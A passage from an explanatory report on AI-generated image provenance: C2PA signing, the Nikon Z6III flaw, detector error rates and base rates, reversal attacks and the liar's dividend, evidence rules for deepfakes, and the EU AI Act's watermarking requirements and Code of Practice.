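C2PA has responded by recording how well protected the signer was. Under version 2.3 of the standard, published in December 2025, device makers can obtain certificates that reflect a device's security. The Conformance Program, which C2PA launched in 2025, decides which products qualify. It has two assurance levels, according to *C2PA conformance program*, a guide from the Content Authenticity Initiative, the community Adobe founded to promote the standard. Applicants explain how their product creates and stores keys and how it prevents misuse. The signing certificate contains the level, so validation software can read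 it. An individual device may get a lower level than its model's maximum.

Google's Pixel 10 was the first device to reach Level 2, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*. Lynch and Hanna (2025), who work on the system at Google, describe it in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*. A security chip in the phone creates and stores the signing keys. Before Google issues a certificate, the phone's hardware has to prove that the phone is genuine, that it started an approved version of Android and that the request came from a registered app. The phone also has a protected clock, separate from the one its owner can change, and can time-stamp pictures offline as long as the phone stays switched on. A photojournalist whose government has shut down the mobile network could still produce a complete record. Lynch and Hanna note that all of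 this depends on the phone having current security updates.

The levels offer limited reassurance. Trust Over IP's *EGWG 2025-05-15* (2025), a summary of a presentation on the program, explains that companies in the first phase had to declare for themselves that they met the requirements, because audits were complex and C2PA wanted to start quickly. Program staff review applicants' documents, but this review provides much weaker evidence than an independent attempt to break the product. Viewers may also never learn the level. In January 2026, Young and colleagues wrote that no guidance yet existed on how the level should affect what people see.

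### The Nikon Z6III

On 27 August 2025, Nikon released software that let its Z6III camera sign photographs. Nikon said the service was mainly for media organisations and creators who need a high level of trust. Within days, the photographer Adam Horshack found a flaw in the camera's multiple-exposure mode, which merges several shots into one picture. He got the camera to sign a picture that came mostly from a camera that could not sign photographs. PetaPixel reported on 5 September that Nikon had suspended the service (*Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue*, 2025). Horshack later got his Z6III to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane.

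Nikon then revoked every certificate it had issued since the launch. In an email quoted in PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), the company told customers that the credentials on their pictures "cannot be used as proof of provenance". Honest photographers lost their proof too, presumably because Nikon couldn't tell from the signatures which pictures had been signed by exploiting the flaw. Cameras that already had a certificate could keep signing pictures until their owners next connected them to Nikon's service.

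The pug picture still passed validation after the revocation. The available validation tools could check for revoked certificates, but didn't do so by default. When Horshack turned the check on, his pictures failed. He thought Nikon had done everything it could, and asked the developers of one open-source tool to turn the check on by default. heise online's *Photo news* reported that other checking sites also continued to accept the fakes. Version 2.3 of the C2PA specification clarifies how validation software should handle information about revoked certificates, but the tools people already use have to be updated separately.

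The hashing and signing worked correctly throughout. The faults were in the software that selected what to sign and in the tools that ignored revocation, and developers can fix both. But a modern camera has many features that combine or process images, and each might allow content that was not captured through the lens to be signed.

### When the record goes missing

IPTC calls C2PA data "removable by design". It argues that many tools have legitimate reasons to delete metadata, and that forcing the data to stay could cause compatibility problems and take control away from users. LinkedIn, for example, displays a "cr" symbol on pictures with valid records but strips the record from the copy it shows, so a reader who saves that copy can't check it independently. Publishers' own websites can also remove records unless configured not to.

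Figures from Japan suggest that images rarely carry a provenance record when someone looks for one. Media Innovation's *来歴情報「C2PA」付き画像は5.8%、生成AI記録ありでも「可能性高い」判定は約4割 Uravation調査* (2026) reports on 31,734 results from an image checker run by the company Uravation. Only 5.8% of the images had C2PA data, and 87.3% had no record of AI generation, capture or editing. People chose which images to check, and many had probably passed through social media first, so the figures don't describe images in general.

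A surviving record can reveal AI generation that the checker would often miss from appearance alone. In the same count, only 39.9% of the images with a record of AI generation had an appearance score of at least 70, the checker's threshold for "highly likely".

A missing record, by contrast, is very weak evidence at present that a picture is fake. Suppose half the pictures that reach an editor are fake, no fake has a camera's signature, and 10% of authentic pictures do. The probability that an unsigned picture is fake is then 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.45), or 53%, barely above the 50% for any picture the editor receives. If 90% of authentic pictures had a signature, the probability would be 91%. IPTC hopes that the absence of a record will one day be a warning. That would require nearly everyone to sign, and authentic pictures that still lacked a signature would then look very suspicious.

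### Adoption at the end of 2026

C2PA (2026) announced in February that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had live applications of its standard. The figure probably overstates how many organisations sign or check files, since IPTC counted a little over 400 C2PA members in July and wrote that many organisations working on support for the standard had yet to launch it.

The products on IPTC's list cover every stage from capture to display. Leica, Nikon, Canon and Sony have released cameras that support the C2PA standard, though the Leica and Nikon models use older versions of it. The Pixel 10's camera app signs every JPEG photograph, while Samsung's Galaxy S25 adds C2PA data only to pictures edited with AI. OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Microsoft sign their AI output. TikTok reads C2PA manifests to label AI content, and YouTube uses them to identify videos that came from a camera. Elsewhere,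 most people see no provenance information unless they install a browser extension.

Broadcasters have made more progress with photographs than with video. France Télévisions was the first to sign its output every day, according to Rat (2025), in *France Télévisions leads the way with operational adoption of C2PA*. It signs its daily news programme as a single finished video file, so the signature proves where the programme came from but not where each clip in it did. After an October summit in Tokyo, 小寺 (2026), in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報 「本物の映像」をどう証明するか、AIと戦争が変えた「C2PA」の意義*, reported that broadcasters were receiving more signed photographs. Video was harder because the record has to stay intact through every system between the lens and the viewer's screen. Adobe Premiere supports the C2PA standard, but specialised news editing software does not, and archives, video servers and encoders also need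 to support it.

Several organisations are working on these gaps. Sony and Reuters presented a way to keep the record intact while editors work on footage almost live (Priestley, 2026, *Sony, Reuters partner on 'world-first' near-live workflow integrating C2PA metadata and TAMS*). The news agency AFP and the software company Dalet plan to finish a trial system for signed news video in the first quarter of 2027 (久遠, 2026, *仏AFPとDalet、ニュース動画の来歴証明で提携 C2PA標準を配信ワークフローに統合へ*). For live streaming, IPTC knew of successful demonstrations in July but no system in regular use.

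### Ukraine's public broadcaster

Suspilne, Ukraine's public broadcaster, launched a trial version of signed provenance records in the summer of 2026. Readers of its website can open a "cr" mark on a photograph to see where the photo came from and how it was edited. Suspilne plans to add audio and video later. It had a good deal of help. The charity BBC Media Action paid for two cameras and software subscriptions, SSL.com supplied free certificates, and an outside specialist provided engineering support.

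A publisher might hope to use signed records against impersonation. Digital Watch's *Lightning Talk #91 Inclusion of the Global Majority in C2pa Technology* summarises a June 2025 session on widening access to C2PA, where a speaker showed fake reports that used the BBC's logo. The Tanzanian outlet Chanzo described the same problem, along with old footage that people recirculated during crises. A signature lets a reader confirm that a photograph came from Suspilne. It is less useful against a fake with Suspilne's logo on a messaging app, because a genuine photograph may also have lost its record. The reader would have to check Suspilne's website to tell whether the image was genuine.

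A developer on the project argues that readers shouldn't need to understand cryptography to know whether they can trust an image. A simple mark is sensible, but it can only confirm the source and the recorded edits. Suspilne, for example, has an archive that goes back to the 1920s. Signing an old film today shows that Suspilne vouches for it, but can't prove when it was shot.

### Who could be exposed or left out

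The human rights group WITNESS generally supports transparency rules for AI but has warned that provenance records can endanger the people who make them. Masnick (2026), in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, quotes a scenario from the group's report in which a documentary filmmaker's editing software attaches her account details to every file she exports. The setting that turns this off is in an advanced panel she has never opened. When she tries to send a clip anonymously to a press freedom organisation, the file includes her name.

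Governments could exploit the same feature. WITNESS points out that a state could, without any change to the standard, require journalists to register their identity before their work may carry verified credentials. Even if the records contained no names, a government that collected an activist's pictures over several months could combine places, times and device details to map that person's movements. Checking a picture can also leave a trace of who checked it.

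C2PA's specification lists privacy and the prevention of harm among its design goals. Use of the standard is voluntary, and the specification strongly encourages developers to let creators control what a record includes. It also allows the redaction of sensitive details from earlier manifests. These are reasonable measures, but the filmmaker's software could comply with all of them, because it offers her a choice. Her safety depends on the software's default settings, which the developer chooses.

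IPTC concedes that many tools don't yet support redaction properly. In the meantime, it recommends that publishers strip all existing records and add a new manifest with only the details they are willing to vouch for. This protects the source but discards the camera's evidence, so the public has to trust the publisher. A newspaper could keep the original file privately in case it later has to defend the picture.

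The Pixel 10 uses a new key for every photograph and needs no user account to obtain certificates, so a record can show that a genuine phone took a picture without showing whose phone it was. This suggests that Paul Reinitz, a consultant quoted by IPTC, is too pessimistic when he says that complete anonymity and verified authenticity can't coexist. But if someone broke the security of one phone, investigators couldn't compare keys to identify the other pictures it had signed, which could make it harder to withdraw the fakes' records without affecting everyone else's.

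A different risk is that people without suitable equipment will be believed less. Young and colleagues expect viewers to become more sceptical of unsigned media as signed media becomes common, and they cite WITNESS's work on people who film human rights abuses without access to provenance tools. Cost is a barrier for organisations too. IPTC estimates that a publisher's certificate costs hundreds to low thousands of dollars or euros a year, and expects integration to cost more. Suspilne, a national broadcaster, relied on a grant for its two cameras.

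The standard is free, and support in ordinary phones should gradually narrow the gap. A witness with an old phone can also send footage to a newsroom that signs it, although the signature proves only that the newsroom accepted the footage. Young and colleagues want secure signing to be widely available, including where internet access is unreliable, and want platforms to avoid discrediting authentic media without a record. A platform that ranked unsigned videos lower today would mostly penalise people who had done nothing wrong, while a forger with a suitable camera and a good screen might still avoid the penalty.

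## What can a newsroom, platform or court conclude from the signals?

Most pictures that reach a newsroom have no signed record, so editors have to rely on a detector's verdict or a watermark check, if they have either. The meaning of a result depends on the tool's error rates and on how common fakes are among pictures from the same source. A picture flagged by the same detector can therefore be very probably fake if it came from one source and probably authentic if it came from another.

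### What an alarm or an all-clear is worth

Take a detector with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%. This is roughly the accuracy that Young and colleagues guess a proprietary detector could reach on media from known generators, provided nobody has altered the media to fool it. If *π* is the share of items that are synthetic, *t* the true positive rate and *f* the false positive rate, the share of flagged items that really are synthetic is

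*πt* / (*πt* + (1 − *π*)*f*).

Suppose a platform receives ten million uploads a day and 1% of them are synthetic. Its detector flags 95,000 of the 100,000 synthetic items, but also 495,000 of the 9.9 million authentic ones. Only about 16% of the flagged items are synthetic. For 95% of the flags to be right, the false positive rate would have to be about one in 2,000.

An editor who checks only suspicious pictures might find that half of them are synthetic. If a detector catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real pictures, 95% of the pictures it flags are synthetic, as are 5% of those it clears. In Mavali and colleagues' test, evasion reduced the share of fakes that the commercial detector HIVE caught to 30%, at a false positive rate of 5%. With those error rates, 42% of cleared pictures are synthetic, only slightly below the initial 50%.

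| Items that are synthetic | Fakes the detector catches | Flagged items that are synthetic | Cleared items that are synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 16% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 30% | 6% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 95% | 95% | 5% |
| 50% | 30% | 86% | 42% |

When fakes are altered to evade a detector, a "fake" result loses much less reliability than an "authentic" result, at least where fakes are common. This holds only if nobody tampers with authentic pictures to make them register as fake, as the attack on HIVE did. An editor should therefore test the photographer's own file, not a copy from someone who disputes the picture.

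An alarm multiplies the odds that an item is synthetic by *t*/*f*, which is 19 for the unattacked detector. An alarm from a second detector multiplies the odds again by its own *t*/*f* only if its errors are independent of the first detector's. Detectors built on the same image features tend to fail together, so two alarms from similar products may provide little more evidence than one.

### What each result supports

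| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Valid manifest | Nobody has changed the file since a trusted signer signed it | Whether the signed statements are true |
| AI company's watermark | That company's system probably made or edited the picture | How much it changed, and whether someone forged the mark |
| Detector alarm | A reason to investigate, stronger where fakes are common | Whether this is one of the false positives |
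| Soft hash match | The database holds a similar picture | Whether the differences alter the meaning |
| Nothing found | Very little | Almost everything |

A valid manifest is the strongest of these results, though it is more reliable when it comes from an AI service's data centre than from a camera with a poorly protected signing key.

How much an editor can conclude from a "nothing found" result depends on what share of fakes carry a readable watermark. Assume that half the pictures the editor checks are fake and that the watermark checker never gives a false positive. If 60% of the fakes carry a readable mark, a picture without one still has a 29% chance of being fake. If only 18% do, as in the sample of GPT-Image-2 pictures from X, the chance is 45%. If none do, because the forgers chose generators that add no mark, the chance stays at 50%.

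### Sixty combinations and two routes to confidence

Young and colleagues worked out what a checker could conclude from manifests, watermarks and soft hashes together. They assumed nearly ideal conditions, in which an AI service creates and signs the media in a secure data centre, adds a watermark, and keeps linked databases of manifests, watermark numbers and soft hashes.

The manifest can match the file, fail to match it or be missing. The watermark check has five possible outcomes. The checker may be unable to reach the service, or the decoder may find no mark. If the decoder finds a mark, it may lead to a stored manifest that matches the file, one that doesn't, or none. The soft hash check has five similar outcomes. In theory that makes 75 combinations, of which attacks and errors could produce 60, according to the study.

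Only 20 of the 60 give high confidence that the file is exactly what the service signed. In these, either the file has a valid manifest whose cryptographic hash matches, or the manifest is missing but a watermark leads to a stored copy whose hash matches. A readable watermark and a matching soft hash are not enough. If a picture has both but fails the cryptographic check, someone has changed it, and a small change can alter what a picture means without altering its soft hash.

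Twenty out of sixty is a count of possible cases and doesn't mean that a third of pictures will pass. Young and colleagues expect most files to give no usable result until signed provenance is more common. The watermark route may also recover fewer pictures than hoped, because a cryptographic hash no longer matches once a platform recompresses the picture. This route mainly helps when a file has lost its manifest but is otherwise unchanged.

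The study advises companies to show the public only high-confidence results, or at least to separate weaker results very clearly, and to give forensic investigators access to the weaker results. Investigators can weigh a doubtful watermark against other evidence, but people scrolling through a feed will probably trust the label.

A public tool that followed Microsoft's advice would have shown nothing for the fake hospital picture of Senator McConnell, which Snopes exposed by its SynthID mark, because a screenshot can't match a stored cryptographic hash. Google and OpenAI took a different approach and opened their watermark checkers to everyone. Microsoft's rule seems right for labels that appear automatically in a feed, but it is harder to justify for a checker that people choose to use, as long as the checker shows how certain the result is.

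### How a truthful label can discredit a real photograph

Suppose an official wants people to disbelieve the photojournalist's picture of the demonstration. He opens it in an AI editing tool and erases a piece of litter from the pavement. The tool signs the result with a manifest that accurately records an AI edit, and it may add its developer's watermark. He posts this copy and invites people to check it. A simple checker labels it AI-generated or AI-modified, and many viewers conclude that the demonstration never happened.

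Young and colleagues call this a reversal attack. Nobody has forged a mark or stolen a key, so stronger watermarks and signatures don't prevent it. Showing a thumbnail of the original picture and highlighting the area that the tool changed helps, because viewers can then see that the edit didn't matter. This works only if platforms keep the manifest and let people open it.

In a variant that is harder to counter, the official asks an image generator for a near copy of the photograph, runs the copy through a detector, and publishes the correct verdict on the copy as though it applied to the original. Highlighting the edited area doesn't help, because the whole copy is synthetic. The photographer has to prove that her picture came first. Young and colleagues consider a digital signature on the original the only trustworthy protection against a claim that a real picture is fake. They also suggest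 that photographers could one day store their manifests in a shared system, where anyone could look up the original and its signing date.

An attacker can also edit the date in unsigned metadata to make a new picture look old. A checker that reads only signed information at least won't show the false date.

### The liar's dividend

Simply calling a recording fake takes less effort. Ferrara (2026) argues in *The Generative AI Paradox* that this can work even on reasonable people. When anyone can make a convincing fake cheaply, an audience that can't check a recording has good reason to trust all recordings less, and guilty people can exploit that doubt. Ferrara offers a theory of how this happens but doesn't measure how often a denial succeeds.

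*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested whether politicians gain support by falsely calling real scandals misinformation. In five survey experiments, more than 15,000 American adults read about real political scandals and responses the politicians might have given. Falsely calling the story misinformation won the politicians more support than staying silent or apologising. The tactic worked against written reports but largely failed against video.

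That exception may not last. The experiments were run before today's video generators existed, when people had more reason to believe what they saw. Research from 2026 on human judgement suggests that people now dismiss genuine video too readily, which would make a denial more persuasive.

People already try to discredit recordings in court by claiming they may be fake. In a lawsuit over a driver's death, Tesla's lawyers suggested that a real 2016 recording of Elon Musk could have been a deepfake, according to Scientific American's *Tech Companies’ New Favorite Solution for the AI Content Crisis Isn’t Enough*. In the Ontario case *R. v. Medow* (2025), the court heard claims that someone had manipulated police body camera footage. The court accepted that deepfakes exist and are improving, but rejected the claims because nothing supported them, as Lee (2026) describes in *What the Canadian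 Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*.

Technical checks can make a denial sound more credible. Young and colleagues warn that people use the results of AI checks to dismiss authentic content, and cite Mahsa Alimardani's January 2026 article in *The Atlantic* on doubt as a weapon in Iran. Flagging an authentic recording as fake is therefore most harmful when someone powerful wants a reason to deny what it shows.

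A denial on its own is poor evidence. A politician caught on a genuine recording has as much reason to call it fake as one targeted by a forger, so the denial should hardly change an editor's estimate of whether the recording is genuine. A specific claim that the editor can check, such as that the politician was in another city at the time, can be more informative.

### Judging by eye and ear

Many people still trust their own judgement when the tools disagree. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) reports a study in which 1,783 adults, including judges and lawyers, classified 28 images, videos, audio clips and pieces of text as authentic or AI-generated. Overall they did slightly but significantly worse than chance, scoring at chance on images and audio and below it on video and text.

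The participants tended to accept synthetic images and audio as genuine and to dismiss genuine video and text as fake. Legal training didn't help, and people felt surest about the kind of material they judged worst. With only 28 items, the score must depend heavily on which ones the researchers chose, and a different set might have put people a little above chance. Roca and colleagues ran a larger experiment as an online game in 2025 and found accuracy only modestly above chance across about 287,000 judgements of images.

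Groups may do better. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now* (Elmas, 2026) studied r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum whose members debate whether pictures and videos are real. In some posts, the submitter knows the answer but withholds it for at least 12 hours. Across 285 of these posts, the group's overall opinion was right 72.3% of the time.

The group correctly identified about 80% of the synthetic items (95 of 119) but also called about 33% of the real ones AI-generated (55 of 166). Its verdict of "AI" therefore multiplies the odds that an item is synthetic by only about 2.4. If 1% of items were synthetic, only about 2% of those the group called AI-generated would be synthetic. Submitters may have picked unusually tricky items, so the group may do better on everyday pictures.

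Over time, the members also seem to have become more inclined to say "AI" without getting better at telling real items from synthetic ones. The odds that they would misjudge a real item rose by about 16% a month, while their accuracy on synthetic items improved at a similar pace. Overall accuracy did not change significantly in the paper's own test, although its introduction reports a decline.

About 70% of the reasoning in individual comments concerned what people could see or hear, such as odd hands or lighting, and only about 4% involved tracing an item to its source. Source tracing appeared 4.3 times as often in the automatic summaries of each discussion as in the comments, so the group gave more weight to this evidence, the most useful kind, once somebody had found it. A newsroom can start with source tracing by looking for the earliest copy and the person who posted it.

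### Disputed recordings in court

US law leaves authenticity largely to human judgement. Under the current Federal Rule of Evidence 901, a party needs only enough evidence to support a finding that a recording is what the party says it is. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* that testimony from someone with knowledge of the recording is usually enough. The jury then decides how much to believe the evidence.

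The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which proposes changes to these rules, has drafted a stricter procedure for deepfakes, called Rule 901(c), but had not approved it by May, according to its *Meeting Agenda* (2026). In the 15 September version that Brinsa describes, a party who claims that generative AI fabricated an item must first produce enough evidence to support such a finding. The party offering the item must then convince the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. Testimony from a witness with knowledge would ordinarily not be enough at that stage, because a good fake can deceive an honest witness. If the judge admits the item, the other side can still challenge it before the jury.

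Requiring some initial evidence limits the liar's dividend, because a party can't trigger the stricter test merely by saying that deepfakes exist. The effect largely depends on what counts as enough evidence. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts for the committee, has proposed eight kinds of supporting fact, including missing metadata, inconsistent timestamps, the absence of the original file, gaps in the chain of custody and independent evidence that contradicts the item. Brinsa points out that at most two of the eight concern what anyone can see or hear in the recording.

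The emphasis on history fits the evidence on human judgement, but some of the listed facts are weak signs of fabrication. A witness who received a genuine phone video through a messaging app may well have neither its metadata nor the original file. If judges treated those gaps as sufficient grounds for the harder test, honest parties would often face it. The photojournalist in the running example should keep her camera files, the frames before and after the disputed one, and a record of who has handled them.

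A detector's result is not on Capra's list, and another draft, Rule 707, would restrict its use at trial. The rule would apply when a party offers AI output without an expert witness. The revised text in Furman (2026), *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result. A detector's score is a prediction by an AI system, so the rule would presumably cover it. Most evidence rules don't bind judges when they decide whether to admit something, so a judge could consider a positive detector result that a jury would not hear about. The judge would need to ask for the detector's false positive rate on similar material.

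Neither draft is close to becoming law, and the ordinary Rule 901 still governs. In 2025 the committee held Rule 901(c) in reserve so it could act quickly if problems arose, according to UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)*. In May 2026 it put off action on Rule 707 and sent deepfakes for further study. On 15 October it heard from an expert panel in Boston, where Shira Anderson, policy counsel at OpenAI, said she did not expect any future scientific method to detect AI images. By November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the AI project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

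IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake Evidence* (2026) reports that only 15 of 931 federal judges surveyed had faced a deepfake challenge. Those who favour waiting can cite this as a sign that the problem seems rare, but the survey could not count fakes that nobody questioned. Brinsa recounts a Texas case in which an informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material that led to an indictment. The government later had the case dismissed, and the informant was then sentenced for obstruction of justice. Nothing in the public record suggests that forensic examination exposed the fabrication, and nobody has established that the informant used AI.

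Wang, Cerrone and Sevier, who ran the study with 28 items, propose a test that looks easier to meet than the committee's. A party challenging the evidence would need only a specific, explicable reason to suspect AI, and the party offering it would then have to prove it authentic on the balance of probabilities. Judges would routinely consider detectors, provenance, custody and expert help, but would not decide on the basis of any single tool. This is a sensible way to treat evidence with such different weaknesses, but it could be expensive, especially for a party who can't afford an expert.

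Canadian judges have guidance but no new rule. Lee explains that the Canadian Judicial Council tells them to apply existing law, and not to dismiss a claim of fakery or accept it just because the technology exists. Wilbur (2026) reports in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* that Ontario is going further for civil cases, with draft rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes.

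### Do imperfect labels do more harm than good?

Courts can hear both sides before they rely on a label, but most viewers see it for only a second or two. Critics argue that labeling some synthetic pictures will make people trust unlabeled pictures too much. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The False Positives of AI Watermarking* (2023) argues that many tools would ignore a proposed law requiring a bright red border around every AI-generated image, so deepfakes without the border could become more believable. Ziv made a similar argument about watermarks and detectors this year.

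Labels justify some extra trust in unlabelled media because they remove fakes from that pool, but people's trust may rise too far. Suppose that an unlabelled fake fools 40% of viewers at first and 50% once they have come to expect labels, while a labelled fake fools nobody. If labels cover 60% of fakes, the share of fake viewings that deceive the viewer falls from 40% to 20%. If they cover only 10%, it rises to 45%. With these invented figures, labels reduce deception only when they cover more than a fifth of fakes.

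The sum counts all fakes as equally harmful, which favours labels. The most dangerous fakes will rarely carry a label, and any extra trust they gain from not having one only does harm. But journalists and judges can learn to ignore a missing label, and casual fakes far outnumber careful ones. Whether labels do more good than harm depends on how much they raise trust in unlabelled fakes, which nobody seems to have measured. Broad labelling of AI output still looks worthwhile for ordinary viewers, provided that newsrooms and courts never accept something as authentic because it has no label.

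Labels that certify authentic pictures carry the opposite risk, that viewers will distrust genuine pictures without a label. Young and colleagues suggest that checkers may then need to say openly that they can't establish where an item came from, so that people look for other evidence instead of assuming the item is fake.

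## What does the law require of marking and detection, and can the methods deliver it?

Labels can help ordinary viewers only if they cover a large share of fakes, and until recently most AI companies decided for themselves whether to mark their systems' output. European Union law has required marking since August 2026, and California has a similar law. The best watermarks for still images can probably survive ordinary handling well enough to meet the European standard. No existing method can guarantee that a mark survives a deliberate attack, but the European law requires robustness only as far as is technically feasible, and it leaves most of the testing to the companies.

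### What Article 50 requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate or manipulate images, video, sound or text to mark the output so that software can read the mark, and to make the output detectable as artificial. A provider is anyone who develops an AI system and offers it in the EU under their own name. The technical solutions must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". Feasibility depends partly on the type of content, the cost and the generally acknowledged state of the art.

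The marking duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems. For systems already on the market, a grace period ran until 2 December (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Providers do not have to mark output generated before 2 August. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is the lower of the two.

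The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) define the four requirements. A solution is effective if it lets people tell the system's output from other content, and reliable if it does so accurately under normal conditions. It is robust if it stays accurate after both common alterations and deliberate attacks, and interoperable if it works across different companies' systems. This definition of "robust" combines the ability to survive innocent changes with security against attackers, which NIST treats as separate properties. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

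The Commission judges feasibility objectively, so a provider can't excuse a weak watermark by citing its small budget. But providers don't have to use methods that haven't been developed or aren't on the market, and "state of the art" means accepted good practice rather than the newest research. A proof that no watermark can survive every attack therefore doesn't put any provider in breach.

It is less clear which product sets the standard. SynthID-O far outlasted the other watermarks in Google's own tests. If any company could license SynthID, a provider with a weaker mark would struggle to argue that nothing better was feasible. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) names five partner companies. But if Google can turn other companies away, a weaker mark may be the best those companies can get.

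### Two layers of marking

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, gives companies a more detailed route to compliance. It is voluntary and appeared on 10 June 2026. According to Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), the Commission found the Code adequate on 8 July, and the AI Board, which represents the member states, agreed the next day. Following the Code makes compliance easier to demonstrate but doesn't conclusively prove it.

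Signatories must put at least two marks on images, video, sound and text documents such as PDFs. One is digitally signed and normally time-stamped metadata that records whether AI generated or manipulated the content. The other is an imperceptible watermark. Signatories may also use a database of soft hashes, but this is never enough alone. Plain text can't carry metadata, so a watermark is enough, and text shorter than 200 tokens (words or parts of words) needs no mark. A signatory may later switch to a single technique if it can prove that the technique performs at least as well.

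Combining a watermark with signed metadata works well against accidental loss, because the watermark usually survives the upload that strips the metadata. The combination adds less protection against deliberate evasion. Deleting metadata takes no skill, so in practice an attacker has to defeat only the watermark. Adding a watermark may also make forgery easier. If a checker reports AI origin whenever it finds either mark, a forger can fake the watermark without having to fake the signed metadata. The Code requires checkers to indicate, where feasible, which kind of mark they found. An editor can then see that a suspicious photograph has a watermark but no signed metadata, although an ordinary upload produces the same combination.

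Signatories also promise to preserve metadata marks on files people feed into their systems, as far as feasible, and not to sell or promote tools for circumventing marks.

### Free checkers

Every signatory must offer a free checker for its marks. A company with fewer than a million monthly users may charge a reasonable fee for heavy use if its checker is expensive to run. Media organisations, fact-checkers, researchers, civil society groups and public authorities can always make unlimited requests for free. The general public must also be able to use the checker if they may see the content.

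Users can also download a digitally signed copy of the result, which includes a cryptographic hash of the file and the time of the check. If an official passed off the verdict on an AI-made copy as a verdict on the photojournalist's picture, the hash would show that he had checked a different file. This helps her only if people ask to see the signed result, because a screenshot of the verdict lacks this protection.

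Detectors that look for generator traces are optional because, as Bontcheva and colleagues explain, they weren't "deemed mature enough" to meet the legal requirements. Signatories who offer them may restrict the results to verified experts. The evidence on evasion supports the decision to make these detectors optional. That decision also means the European system relies on marks that companies add deliberately, and hardly at all on traces that models leave by accident.

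Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, objects that a company can comply fully while a person who receives a marked picture in a group chat learns nothing from the mark. The Act requires that people receive the information by the time of their first exposure to the content, but for hidden marks, the Commission takes "first exposure" to mean the moment when someone opens the checker to check an item. People and organisations that use AI professionally to make deepfakes have a separate duty to label them visibly.

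### One picture and many checkers

If a picture has no metadata, an editor can't tell which company's checker to try. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their watermark checkers work together in at least one of several ways. They can adopt a standard method for sending a file to the right checkers, run a shared checker, add a "signpost" (a publicly readable mark that shows which checker to use), or choose another solution that works comparably well.

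Running many checkers affects accuracy as well as convenience. Suppose a hundred companies each have their own watermark and each checker has a false positive rate of 0.1%. If the errors are independent, an unmarked photograph that goes through all hundred has a 9.5% chance of at least one false alarm. A signpost would avoid most of these errors, because the editor would run only the checker it names. But anyone can read a signpost, including someone who wants to know which watermark to attack, and it may be easier to remove or fake than the watermark itself. The Code requires that the chosen solution not weaken other watermarks and that it include safeguards against misuse, but it gives no method for doing either.

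### What "robust" means in the Code

Commitment 3, on robustness, requires marks and checkers together to "maintain intended performance levels" under common alterations and attacks, as far as is technically feasible. The Code requires "low error rates" in its reliability measure but sets no minimum detection rate or maximum false positive rate.

The requirements are stricter for typical processing than for attacks. Signatories must ensure that their solutions are robust to typical processing, including compression, screenshots, cropping, rotation, voice enhancement, and printing and rescanning. For attacks, they must only ensure that their solutions are assessed for robustness to copying, removal, regeneration and modification of marks. Each company decides which attacks plausibly threaten its own content.

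The Code also defines robustness to attack as the ability to verify a mark's integrity, that is, to check whether anyone has altered it to misrepresent the content's origin. This definition fits forgery better than removal, because a completely removed mark can't be checked. Removal should still show up in the error rates, which signatories must also measure after attacks.

The table compares some of the named changes with the test results described earlier.

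| Change named in the Code | How the Code classes it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping, rotation, compression | Typical processing | SynthID-O survives almost always, several other watermarks often fail |
| Screenshots | Typical processing | A SynthID mark survived on the fake McConnell picture, which is only one case |
| Voice enhancement | Typical processing | Software for improving speech can remove watermarks |
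| Removal, including regeneration | Malicious behaviour | The best contest teams removed at least 89% of marks from images |
| Copying a mark to another picture | Malicious behaviour | Google trains SynthID to resist this |

The Code's robustness requirement is hardest to meet for speech, because voice enhancement, one of the everyday operations the Code lists, can remove the watermark. A voice-cloning company could truthfully report that it uses good current technology and still not meet the requirement. The feasibility clause would probably protect the company from a fine, but if enhancement had removed the watermark, a journalist checking a suspicious recording could not detect it.

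Some image checkers may also fall short. Meta's did badly on cropped pictures in the Reuters test in July, although the marking duty did not yet apply then and *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Reinisch, 2026) describes the checker as a research demo. A similar result since December would be hard to reconcile with the Code, which specifically mentions cropping.

### Who tests the claims

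Under Commitment 4, signatories test their marks and checkers before putting a system on the market and regularly afterwards, in conditions that represent real use. Until an officially recognised benchmark exists, they may use "internal benchmarks and industry best practices". Having independent experts attack the system is optional. Authorities can ask for the documentation and access to the tools.

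The weakest part of the arrangement is that companies test their own methods. Tramèr and colleagues found that developers' own tests can miss serious weaknesses, and a company has more reason than an academic to stop testing once the results look good. Each company can also choose its test photographs, attack strengths and false positive rate, so two companies that both report 99% detection may have measured very different things. The Code doesn't require companies to publish these figures, so a newsroom may never learn how often a checker flags authentic photographs.

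### Open checkers help attackers too

A public checker lets an attacker see whether each attempt to remove or forge a mark has worked. To address this, Bontcheva and colleagues require good cybersecurity practice wherever uncontrolled access could compromise the marks, and encourage limits on how many requests a user can make.

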